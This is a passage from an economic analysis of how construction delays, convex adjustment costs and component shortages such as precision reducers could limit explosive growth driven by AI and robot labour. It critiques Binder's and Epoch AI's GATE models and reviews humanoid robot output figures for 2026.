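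An arithmetic error makes the delays look less important than they are. Erdil and Besiroglu compare η with the constant that converts assets into annual output, which they put at two-thirds a year, and infer that delays matter substantially only if they average far more than 18 months. But 30% growth with a savings rate of 0.2 requires this constant to be 0.30/0.2, or 1.5 a year. Two-thirds is its inverse, the value of the economy's assets in years of output. With the correct constant, their method gives a benchmark of eight months, and delays of a few years are well above that.

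Other uncertainties are larger than the uncertainty about construction delays. In the model, a tenfold increase in the price of an AI worker cuts growth from 30% to 6%, while a two-year delay cuts it by less than a third. A modest fall in price would also offset the delay. To remain explosive with a two-year average delay, the economy needs a frictionless growth rate of 0.40 instead of 0.30, which the model reaches if the price of an AI worker falls from $15,000 to about $10,000. At the cited rate of decline, with hardware prices halving every two and a half years, this takes about 18 months.

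A construction delay always reduces growth, whereas the price of an AI worker could turn out higher or lower than expected. The delay therefore belongs in the central estimate, even if it adds little to the range around it. Whether including it changes the conclusion depends on the frictionless rate, r. If r is 0.8, growth stays above 0.4 with a two-year average delay, so ignoring the delay would not change whether growth is explosive.

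### Binder's growth rates with delays

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds delays to the full input-output calculation, in which each industry needs its own mix of buildings and equipment. The official accounts already include some of the cost of waiting, because investors who tie up money at 5% interest need a higher return. At that rate, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the effective cost of capital. In an economy growing at 0.49 a year, the same delay multiplies the cost by about 2.7, because the resources could have grown by that factor in other uses.

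Binder therefore increases the capital requirement for each good according to how long it waits, and recalculates the maximum growth rate. Waiting adds less to the capital requirement when growth is slower, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate he assumes matches the one he gets. His results below assume that equipment runs round the clock with realistic downtime and that everything is reinvested.

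| Average wait for buildings | Growth rate: no wait for equipment | 1.2 months for equipment | 3 months for equipment | 6 months for equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

With an average wait of six months for buildings and 1.2 months for equipment, the growth rate is 0.66 a year. Binder has also quoted 0.63 for this case, but the table gives that rate for a three-month wait for equipment. Even the slowest combination gives 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. This fits Binder's August 2026 summary that the economy would double in well under two years with construction lags included.

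The one-good formula gives almost the same result where the two calculations are comparable. With a six-month delay for all capital, it reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, and Binder's figure is 0.58. The full model matters more when the delays for buildings and equipment differ. A two-year delay for all capital would reduce the growth rate to about 0.37, but a two-year delay for buildings alone reduces it only to 0.49, because buildings make up only about half of the capital.

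Slow delivery and installation of machines would harm growth at least as much as slow construction of buildings, although record construction times for factories get most of the attention. A six-month wait for equipment alone reduces growth to 0.64, a slightly larger reduction than a six-month wait for buildings alone causes.

The waits in the table are averages, so six months for buildings means roughly a one-year build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts construction of most factories today at one to two years. With a 1.2-month wait for equipment, those build times give growth of 0.59 to 0.66. If robot crews could reduce construction to between three and six months, the average wait would be two to three months and growth about 0.70. Binder's assumption about robot construction therefore has a fairly small effect on growth. If robots don't speed up construction at all and factories still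 take two years to build, the economy doubles in 14 months instead of 12.

Delays reduce growth more when the economy uses its equipment more intensively, as the next table shows. The figures, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, include higher mining and fuel costs and assume average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last column also accounts for the share of output that people might choose to consume.

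| Use of equipment | Growth rate without delays | With delays | Share lost to delays | With delays and consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in current operations | 0.51 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.23 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 14% | 0.30 |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.70 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.32 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.20 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.57 |

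Consumption reduces growth far more than the delays do. Together they lower the growth rate in the first row to 0.23 a year, or a yearly rise of 26%, which is below the explosive threshold. Growth in the other rows stays above it.

Binder later gave each industry its own delays. This version includes shipping time and the time goods spend in production, and it adds commissioning time for 19 industries, mostly heavy ones such as metals, chemicals, cement and chipmaking. It gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year, slightly above the 0.66 in the simpler calculation, even though it covers more kinds of delay.

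The result is this high because Binder leaves out permits and order backlogs, and assumes that robots build, commission and manufacture much faster than people do now. Binder also assumes that shipping is up to three times as fast as it is now, and that robots and computing have no delay of their own.

The figure of 0.68 therefore applies to an economy that has already learned to build very quickly and whose governments don't slow it down. It isn't evidence that builders could achieve these times. The simpler table better supports Binder's conclusion, because growth in it stays high even with construction times that are ordinary today.

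### How much delay explosive growth can withstand

The two formulas can also be used in reverse to find the frictionless rate an economy needs for its output to grow by 30% a year despite a given delay.

| Average delay | Rate needed with a gradual delay | Rate needed with a fixed delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.44 |
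| 3 years | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 5 years | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Binder's 0.79 economy, reinvesting everything, could withstand a fixed delay of just over four years on all its capital. With spending spread evenly over construction, growth would fall below the threshold only if plants took more than seven years to build. The measured build times for factories, chip plants and data centres are all well below that. Most equipment also arrives much sooner than the buildings, so the actual margin is wider.

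If the economy reinvests only half its output, its frictionless growth rate falls to about 0.40, leaving a much smaller margin. Growth then drops below 30% a year once the average delay exceeds 19 months, which corresponds to about three years of construction. Ordinary factories take less time, but an American chip plant that is slow to reach normal yield could take longer. However, growth would fall below 30% only if the whole economy were about that slow.

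Construction delays of realistic length can remove a sixth to a quarter of Binder's growth rate. They cannot by themselves reduce growth from a doubling every year to a few percent a year, but they can keep growth below the threshold when the frictionless rate is only slightly above it, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. Unlike the loss from a slow start, this loss continues after the first plants have opened. A fixed delay also removes a larger share of growth as the frictionless rate rises, so delays matter more if better technology keeps raising that rate.

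Construction delays would shorten if the economy sped up, because firms would have much more reason to reduce them. At 5% interest, a buyer should pay at most about 2.5% more to get the same plant six months sooner. In an economy growing at 0.49 a year with everything reinvested, the buyer could pay up to 28% more. Firms would pay for night shifts, spare machines and rushed deliveries that make no financial sense today, and would keep cutting delays until saving another month cost more than it was worth.

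## Why building faster costs more per unit

A firm that pays for night shifts and rushed deliveries gets its plant sooner, but each unit of capacity costs more. Economists call such costs *convex*, meaning that adding capacity twice as fast costs more than twice as much per year. Building faster therefore reduces how much capital a given sum buys, whereas a construction lag delays capital that investors have already paid for.

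### Where the extra cost comes from

Overtime is the simplest cause. US law entitles most hourly workers to one and a half times their normal pay beyond 40 hours a week. A crew that works 60 hours instead of 40 does 50% more work, if fatigue doesn't slow it down, but earns 70 hours' pay. The average cost per hour rises by 17%, and each extra hour costs 50% more than a normal one. Rushing also wastes materials, because builders who start before the design is finished may have to tear out and redo part of the work.

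Some workers are scarce at any wage. A chip plant needs engineers who have brought a similar plant up to normal yield, and their number is limited. When several plants start at once, their owners bid up these engineers' pay and fill the remaining posts with less experienced people.

Firms also bid against each other for equipment. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10% US tax credit for investment raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so a large part of the subsidy went to the sellers. AI firms now face similar pressure. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, cite an earnings release in which Meta added $10 billion to its planned spending for 2026, partly because components had become more expensive.

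A higher price and wasted work can cost the buyer the same amount, but only wasted work directly reduces what the whole economy can build. When a sold-out transformer maker doubles its price, the transformer takes no more steel or labour to make, and the maker can invest the profit in another factory. But if a contractor has to replace a badly laid foundation, the original concrete is lost.

AI labour could remove some of these causes. Firms don't have to pay overtime for robots, and once an AI system has learned a specialist's job, they can run more copies of it. Competition for equipment would probably last longer, because suppliers have to build new plants before they can deliver more.

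### Why firms spread investment over time

The textbook version of a convex cost is quadratic. Suppose a firm has capital worth K and adds capital worth I in a year, both valued at normal prices. Its total spending is

I + (a/2) × I²/K

The second term is the adjustment cost. The constant a, measured in years, sets how steeply it rises. Dividing the total cost by I gives the cost per unit, 1 + (a/2) × I/K. With a = 1, a firm that adds 10% to its capital in a year pays 5% more than the normal price per unit, and one that doubles its capital pays 50% more.

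This gives firms a reason to spread investment out. With a = 1, a firm with $100 million of capital pays $150 million to double it in one year. It pays about $121 million if it adds $50 million a year for two years, and about $104 million if it adds $10 million a year for ten years. But spreading investment out also delays the earnings from the new capital.

The best pace balances the two. At any moment, one more unit of capital costs 1 + a × I/K, which is more than the average because buying it also raises the cost of the other units. The firm should keep investing until this equals the value of an extra installed unit, which economists call q. The rule is therefore

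I/K = (q − 1)/a

If the adjustment-cost parameter a is 1 and installed capital is worth 10% more than its purchase price, the firm should add 10% to its capital each year. Doubling its capital in a year is justified only if installed capital is worth twice its purchase price.

Nobody can directly observe the value of one extra machine, but Fumio Hayashi (1982), in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q*, showed when economists can infer it from stock market values. If a firm has no power over prices, and doubling its capital, labour and investment doubles both its output and its adjustment costs, then q equals the firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its capital. Economists could then estimate *a* by comparing firms' investment with their market values.

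The quadratic cost also has a simple effect on growth. In the one-good economy used to analyse construction delays, new investment is rK a year, where r is the frictionless growth rate. If replacing worn-out plant costs the normal price and expansion costs extra, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g + (a/2) × g² = r

With r = 0.8 and a = 1, growth falls to 0.61 a year. This equation has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for gradual delay, with a/2 in place of the average delay. An a of one year therefore reduces growth as much as an average delay of six months. The equation treats the whole cost as lost output, so it overstates the slowdown if part of the cost is only a higher price paid to suppliers.

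The premium per unit for building faster depends on additions relative to the existing stock, so it does not shrink as the economy grows. An economy that grows by 60% every year pays the same premium every year. Convex costs therefore lower the growth rate for as long as fast growth continues, and the premium rises if growth accelerates.

### How management limits a firm's growth

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's own management limits how fast it can expand. Managers who know the firm have to plan the expansion and train new managers, and the firm cannot hire people who already know it from the outside. If a firm adds 10% to its management in a year, one manager in eleven is new. If it doubles its management, half the managers are new, and the other half have spent much of the year teaching them. Economists call this the *Penrose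 effect*. It limits a firm's rate of growth but not its eventual size, because this year's recruits can train next year's.

Hirofumi Uzawa (1969) expressed the idea mathematically in *Time Preference and the Penrose Effect in a Two-Class Model of Economic Growth*. He let K stand for a firm's managerial capacity as well as its physical capital. To grow at the rate g, the firm must spend φ(g) on investment for each unit of K, and φ rises ever more steeply as g increases. The textbook formula is the special case φ(g) = g + (a/2)g².

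AI managers could weaken the Penrose effect considerably, because a copy of an AI system starts with everything the original has learned about the firm. Copies would still need to learn about new sites, suppliers and customers, but they would largely remove the slowest step in Penrose's account, in which experienced managers pass on their knowledge one recruit at a time.

### The cost function in Epoch AI's GATE model

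Epoch AI built convex costs into a model of the whole transition to AI labour, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in order to make people as well off as possible over time. Adding to the stock of computing costs

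(Q/(χaH)) × ((a × i × H/Q + 1)^χ − 1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the existing stock of computing capacity, in operations a year.
- H is the capacity that one dollar buys at the base price, so Q/H is what the stock would cost at that price.
- i is the value of the new hardware at the base price, in dollars a year.
- a is the adjustment timescale in years. Costs become serious when a year's additions approach 1/a of the stock.
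- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the exponent, which sets how sharply costs rise after that.

The cost per unit depends only on yearly additions as a share of the stock, x = iH/Q. It equals total spending divided by i, which is the base price times ((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χax). With a = 1, χ = 3 and yearly additions equal to the whole stock (x = 1), each unit costs (2³ − 1)/3, or about 2.33, times the base price. When χ = 2, the formula becomes the textbook quadratic, which GATE uses for all other capital.

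GATE's defaults for computing are χ = 4 and a = 2 years. Users can set χ between 3 and 5 and a between 1 and 4 years. For other capital, the default is a = 1 year. The table shows the cost per unit as a multiple of the base price.

| Yearly additions, as a share of the stock | Other capital, default | Computing, mildest setting | Computing, default | Computing, steepest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
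| 30% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 2.33 | 10 | 156 |
| 300% | 2.5 | 7 | 100 | about 6,200 |

GATE assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so adding 30% a year only keeps the stock constant. Under the model's default settings, adjustment costs raise the price of even these replacements to 2.3 times the base price.

*GATE* bases its choice of χ on the chip industry's long construction times and its dependence on specialised machines and materials, which suggest that computing should have a higher exponent than the 2 used for ordinary capital. These are sensible reasons to expect steeper costs, but they do not show that the exponent should be 4. Construction times also provide little evidence of how much more a firm would pay to build faster. The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's construction times for chip plants. Because *GATE* uses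 the cost function partly to represent construction lags, anyone who added separate lags would count some of the same friction twice.

GATE appears to misstate the effect of the timescale, a. It says that if a is one year and costs are quadratic, an investor who spends as much in a year as the whole stock is worth loses about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, and the other 73% becomes capital. At the default settings for computing, the loss would be 63%.

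Recent experience suggests that GATE's default for computing is too steep. Li estimated that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If 30% of the stock also needed replacing, additions were running at about 125% of the stock a year, and under the default they would cost about 15 times the base price. But the base price comes from the $30,000 to $40,000 that buyers were paying for an Nvidia H100 processor while the stock was already growing fast.

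AI firms may have avoided such costs because they began as small customers of a large industry and could divert logic chips from other buyers without waiting for new plants. GATE's formula leaves this out because it bases cost only on growth relative to the existing stock of computing. As AI takes a larger share of chip production, fewer chips are left to divert, and costs could rise towards GATE's figures. Because the formula is smooth, it also allows an investor to buy more at some price even when suppliers have nothing left to sell. The paper acknowledges that limits on electricity and chip manufacturing could slow growth in ways that its cost function misses.

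### What GATE predicts

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE's default run predicts 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 despite these costs, a figure they call extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes the explosive threshold when AI can do 50% to 70%.

The model also has three optional frictions. One reduces the payoff from research, because AI developers capture only part of the benefit their discoveries bring to others. Another makes investors uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, the model's economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

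Both runs use the same adjustment costs, so comparing them does not show how much those costs slow growth. A run with the costs set close to zero would show this, but Epoch AI has not published one.

Steep costs do not stop growth in the model, apparently because automating work is worth so much. World wages come to about $50 trillion a year, and the planner counts the whole benefit of automating that work, so paying several times the normal price for computing is worthwhile. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The five largest American investors in AI infrastructure spent $381 billion on all their capital projects that year, according to Wachter and Wachter. Adding the research friction and uncertain investors to the model reduces the planner's AI spending only from 24% to 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why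 actual investment is so much lower.

Economists who reviewed the GATE model questioned its adjustment costs and its growth predictions. Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, praised the model as a starting point for debate but called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer reason for the formula used for ordinary capital. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the economy could overcome so many adjustment frictions in two years. Benzell objected that the model treats all physical capital other than computing as the same, although full automation would mean replacing most of today's equipment with a different kind. Even when he set the computing needed for full automation to the highest value allowed, the model still predicted 10%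 growth in 2030.

These criticisms apply most strongly to the dates GATE predicts. Epoch AI itself advises people to use the model for qualitative patterns and describes its numerical predictions as much less reliable. On adjustment costs, the model shows only that an investor who expects an enormous return will pay a great deal to build quickly, not how much they would have to pay.

### How large adjustment costs have been

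Estimates of adjustment costs vary widely with the method used. Hayashi compared investment with stock market values for US companies between 1952 and 1978, and his results imply that a is more than 20 years. At that value, a firm that added 10% to its capital in a year would pay about twice the normal price for the new capital. Few economists now believe costs are that high. Share prices move for many reasons unrelated to the return on new machines, and this noise makes investment look less responsive to q than it is, so the estimate of a comes out too high.

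Studies that don't use share prices to estimate adjustment costs find much lower costs. Robert Hall's *Measuring Factor Adjustment Costs* (2004) examined annual data on how much capital, labour and materials US industries used as prices and demand changed. If adjustment were expensive, industries would be slow to change their capital and labour. Hall found little evidence of substantial adjustment costs for either.

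In *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, Russell Cooper and John Haltiwanger (2006) followed about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1988. In an average year, about 8% of the plants invested almost nothing, while nearly a fifth added more than 20% to their capital. A quadratic cost alone would produce steady investment instead of such bursts. The model that fitted best combined a small quadratic cost (an *a* of about 0.15 years), a loss of about a fifth of a plant's profits in any year it invested, and a small loss on reselling equipment.

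Such lumpy costs do not penalise fast growth in the same way. If an expansion causes the same disruption whatever its size, adding a lot of capacity at once is cheaper than adding a little every year. A fast-growing plant spreads the disruption over more new capital. *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) also found no quadratic cost of investment at American listed manufacturers, but estimated that these firms lost about a third of the value of their capital when they resold it. The risk of that loss makes firms cautious about expanding when they are unsure that demand will last.

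For ordinary capital, GATE relies on two other studies. It reports that Groth (2005) found *a* to be roughly one to three years for the UK between 1970 and 2000, and that estimates in Groth and Khan (2010) mostly fell between 0.1 and 10, depending on the data and the formula.

The next table applies these values to all capital in the one-good economy. The last row uses GATE's default for computing.

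| Adjustment cost | Growth rate if r = 0.8 | Growth rate if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic, a = 0.15 years | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic, a = 1 year | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic, a = 3 years | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic, a = 20 years | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GATE's default for computing | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Explosive growth requires a growth rate of at least 0.26 a year. If r is 0.8, close to Binder's round-the-clock rate with everything reinvested, growth stays explosive unless a exceeds about 16 years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, so that r is 0.4, the limit is four years. In Erdil and Besiroglu's worked example, it is only about one year. Most of the estimates of a would therefore leave Binder's economy growing explosively, but considerably more slowly.

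Every estimate of adjustment costs comes from an economy growing by a few percent a year, so applying them to growth of 50% is extrapolation. Suppose the cost per unit is 5% above normal when additions are 10% of the stock. If this premium rises in proportion to additions, as in the quadratic cost formula, it reaches 25% when additions are 50% of the stock. If it rises with the square of additions, it reaches 125%. Data from additions of around 10% would hardly distinguish the two cases, especially when the measurements are noisy.

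The plants Cooper and Haltiwanger studied sometimes expanded quickly, but one at a time. A plant that added 30% to its capital bought machines from suppliers whose total sales were growing slowly, so it had little effect on prices. If every plant expanded by 50% in the same year, machine makers and their suppliers would have to expand too. The plant-level figures mostly measure disruption inside the plant and leave out competition for equipment and specialists. Industry-level figures like Hall's share part of this problem, since few industries grew fast enough to strain their suppliers.

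The old estimates could also be too high. Machine makers in a slow-growing economy have no reason to keep spare capacity or to design products they can scale up quickly. If they expected demand to rise by half every year, they would plan for it, and some of the extra cost of building quickly would disappear. Costs at 50% growth could therefore be higher or lower than the old estimates, and evidence from slow growth doesn't show which error is larger.

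### What AI firms' investment implies about returns

AI infrastructure is already expanding much faster than the rest of the economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They use this spending to infer what firms expect to gain.

One estimate assumes that firms invest until the last dollar just earns its required return, and that the AI sector's productivity jumped once, shortly before 2024. Without adjustment costs, the amount of capital firms want rises in proportion to productivity, so the size of the jump can be calculated from the growth in capital. The estimate also assumes that capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, which implies a starting stock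 of $620 billion. To account for $2,452 billion of spending from 2024 to 2027, productivity must have risen about 2.7-fold. That alone would raise GDP by about 5% by 2030. Two further jumps of the same size would raise it by 58%.

The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the level of these firms' spending is hard to interpret because it includes projects unrelated to AI. If part of the $155 billion was for warehouses and offices, the AI sector started smaller and the implied jump is larger. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that the estimate also requires strong assumptions about market power and adjustment costs. If firms are overinvesting because each hopes to win the whole market, the true gain is smaller than their spending implies. Wachter and Wachter accept that investment reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

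Because of adjustment costs, some of the spending pays for speed instead of equipment, so capital grows by less than the amount spent. But firms that knowingly pay this premium must expect a higher return on each machine, which implies a larger jump in productivity.

In a rough calculation that follows the spending year by year, capital rises 3.5-fold without adjustment costs, from $620 billion to about $2,160 billion by the end of 2027. (Wachter and Wachter get 2.7 because they treat the whole expansion as happening at once, which leaves more wear and tear to replace.) The other rows apply GATE's cost functions to the same spending, on the assumption that each dollar must earn the same return as in 2022. They use Wachter and Wachter's production function, in which doubling the return on capital requires productivity to rise 2.8-fold relative to capital.

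| Assumed adjustment cost | Growth in capital, 2022–2027 | Cost of the last unit, relative to 2022 | Implied growth in AI productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5-fold | 1.0 | 3.5-fold |
| GATE's default for other capital | 3.0-fold | 1.4 | 4.8-fold |
| GATE's default for computing | 2.0-fold | 2.8 | About 9-fold |

The same spending could therefore imply a productivity gain of 3.5-fold or 9-fold. The calculation leaves out some effects that would change these figures. Firms might accept a lower return on capital bought now because it makes later expansion cheaper, but they might also demand a higher return because equipment bought at peak prices could lose value when the rush ends.

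AI investment has risen every year since 2023, which does not fit the textbook formula of quadratic costs either. Under that formula, a firm should invest most just after a single jump in productivity, when its capital is furthest below the desired level, and then slow down. Wachter and Wachter therefore assume instead that, from 2029, firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. This assumption affects when growth arrives but not their estimate of the productivity jump.

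Firms may have raised their expectations each year as AI improved, in which case there was no single jump to measure. Or they may have wanted to invest more from the beginning but had to wait for chips, power and buildings. The early spending figures would then understate the returns that firms expected.

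## How fast robot production could grow

AI systems can do office work with chips alone, but physical work also requires robots. In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière consider how fast robot production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. Billions of people do such work, so firms could sell almost any number of robots. Output would therefore depend on how quickly firms could build factories and obtain parts. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion.

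### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

Their starting point is output in 2025 and its growth since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

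Humanoid output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031 if it kept doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, both because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million and because most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They think quadrupeds are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security.

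Installations of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, are growing far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts installations at more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%, and forecasts 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The forecast implies growth of about 7% a year after 2026, a rate at which annual installations would double in about ten years.

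Humanoid shipments have stayed close to their earlier trend. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

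Other counts for the first half of the year vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, while the research firm IDC found nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Output is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, although Counterpoint and IDC both found that shipments had grown roughly four- or fivefold in a year.

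Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 robots in six months. By late 2026, humanoids could move, sort and inspect goods in well-prepared settings, and some worked on production lines for electronics and car parts. They could not yet switch freely between jobs as people do. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla limits the Optimus humanoids in its factories to supervised areas and programs them for specific tasks.

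Tesla nevertheless plans to make far more of them. In May 2026 it stopped building two car models at its Fremont plant and converted the line to Optimus. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. According to Lambert, the next target is more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, a rate that would match Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments in 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the line could eventually make a million robots a year but would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In December, he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

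### What past demand shocks suggest

No robot maker has yet faced the surge in demand that a truly capable robot would cause, so Denain and Rivière looked at six earlier cases, most of them in wartime, in which demand for a complex product jumped. They compared yearly multipliers (one year's output divided by the previous year's). The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

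| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

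Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock makes production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. The range runs from Soviet tanks to American fighters, which they count among the most comparable cases, and excludes synthetic rubber and drones. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, so large multipliers were easy to reach, but the industry took four years to build even with heavy government funding. The drone multiplier of 1.32 is puzzlingly low, because production for the Ukraine war rose from small workshops to more than two million drones a year. The figure probably covers a wider group of drones.

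"1.4 to 2.2 times faster" refers to the annual multiplier, not the percentage growth rate. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it multiplies by 2.3 a year. A shock would raise that multiplier to between 3.2 and 5.1, and output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months. They expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, although their range of ratios gives up to 20 months for arms.

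Raising the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the continuous growth rate, however fast the product was growing before. Applying this range to every industry assumes that slow-growing industries gain as much as fast-growing ones. Six cases are too few to test that assumption, and the gains in those cases ranged from 0.17 to about 1.5.

Robot production could grow faster than the wartime comparison suggests, because robots that replaced most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, and investors would pay more to remove each obstacle. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, whereas robot makers would have to outbid other buyers for inputs. The Allies also had working fighters and tanks to copy, while Tesla is still changing its robot's design. Lambert notes that the robots Tesla builds now are not the version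 it intends to sell.

Denain and Rivière assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months before a shock at the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. The 2026 figures fit this well, since two nine-month doublings from a mid-2026 rate of 54,000 a year give 216,000. After the shock, three years of growth at the accelerated rates would raise output to between 10 million and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

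### Factories and workers for ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière estimated the factory space needed to make ten million humanoids a year, to check whether such numbers are physically possible. The robot maker Agility produces 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant and aims for 10,000. If it reaches 60% of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. At that density, ten million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's car factory in Texas.

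A plant that large takes about 2,000 people to build, so 20 of them take about 40,000. If they resemble battery factories, which need about as many people to run as to build, running them would take about another 40,000. If they resemble car plants, which need two to three times as many people to run as to build, it would take 80,000 to 120,000. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills.

Agility's plans imply a much larger workforce. It expects to employ 500 people at its plant, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 across 110 million square feet. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people for each robot, but even 800,000 is small compared with the 12 million or more people who work in American manufacturing. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to hold back production.

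The floor space is harder to judge, because Agility's plant would have to produce at least 12 times as much as it does now. Tesla is planning for much denser production. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes a new building beside the Texas car factory where Tesla eventually wants to make ten million robots a year. Builders had put up most of its steel frame by September, about six months after work began. If Tesla's plan is realistic, one site could match the output of Denain and Rivière's 20 sites, but the company has not yet shown that it can make even 1,000 robots a week.

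### The shortage of precision reducers

Besides final assembly, each robot needs thousands of parts from other factories. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each main component with the number a humanoid uses. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful, and even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera output. The table lists the components that would run short first, assuming robot makers could buy the entire current supply.

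| Component | Humanoids a year that current supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint positions | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

A *reducer* is a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière's typical design uses six planetary reducers, mainly in joints that bear weight, and four cycloidal reducers in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type limits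 humanoid output to 500,000 a year.

This is about nine times the likely output for 2026. If output doubled every seven to nine months and suppliers did not expand, humanoid makers would reach the limit during 2028. The real limit is lower because industrial robots and other machines use the same parts. If Optimus used the same mix of reducers as Denain and Rivière's design, Tesla's Fremont line alone would need twice the world's current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers to make its planned million robots a year.

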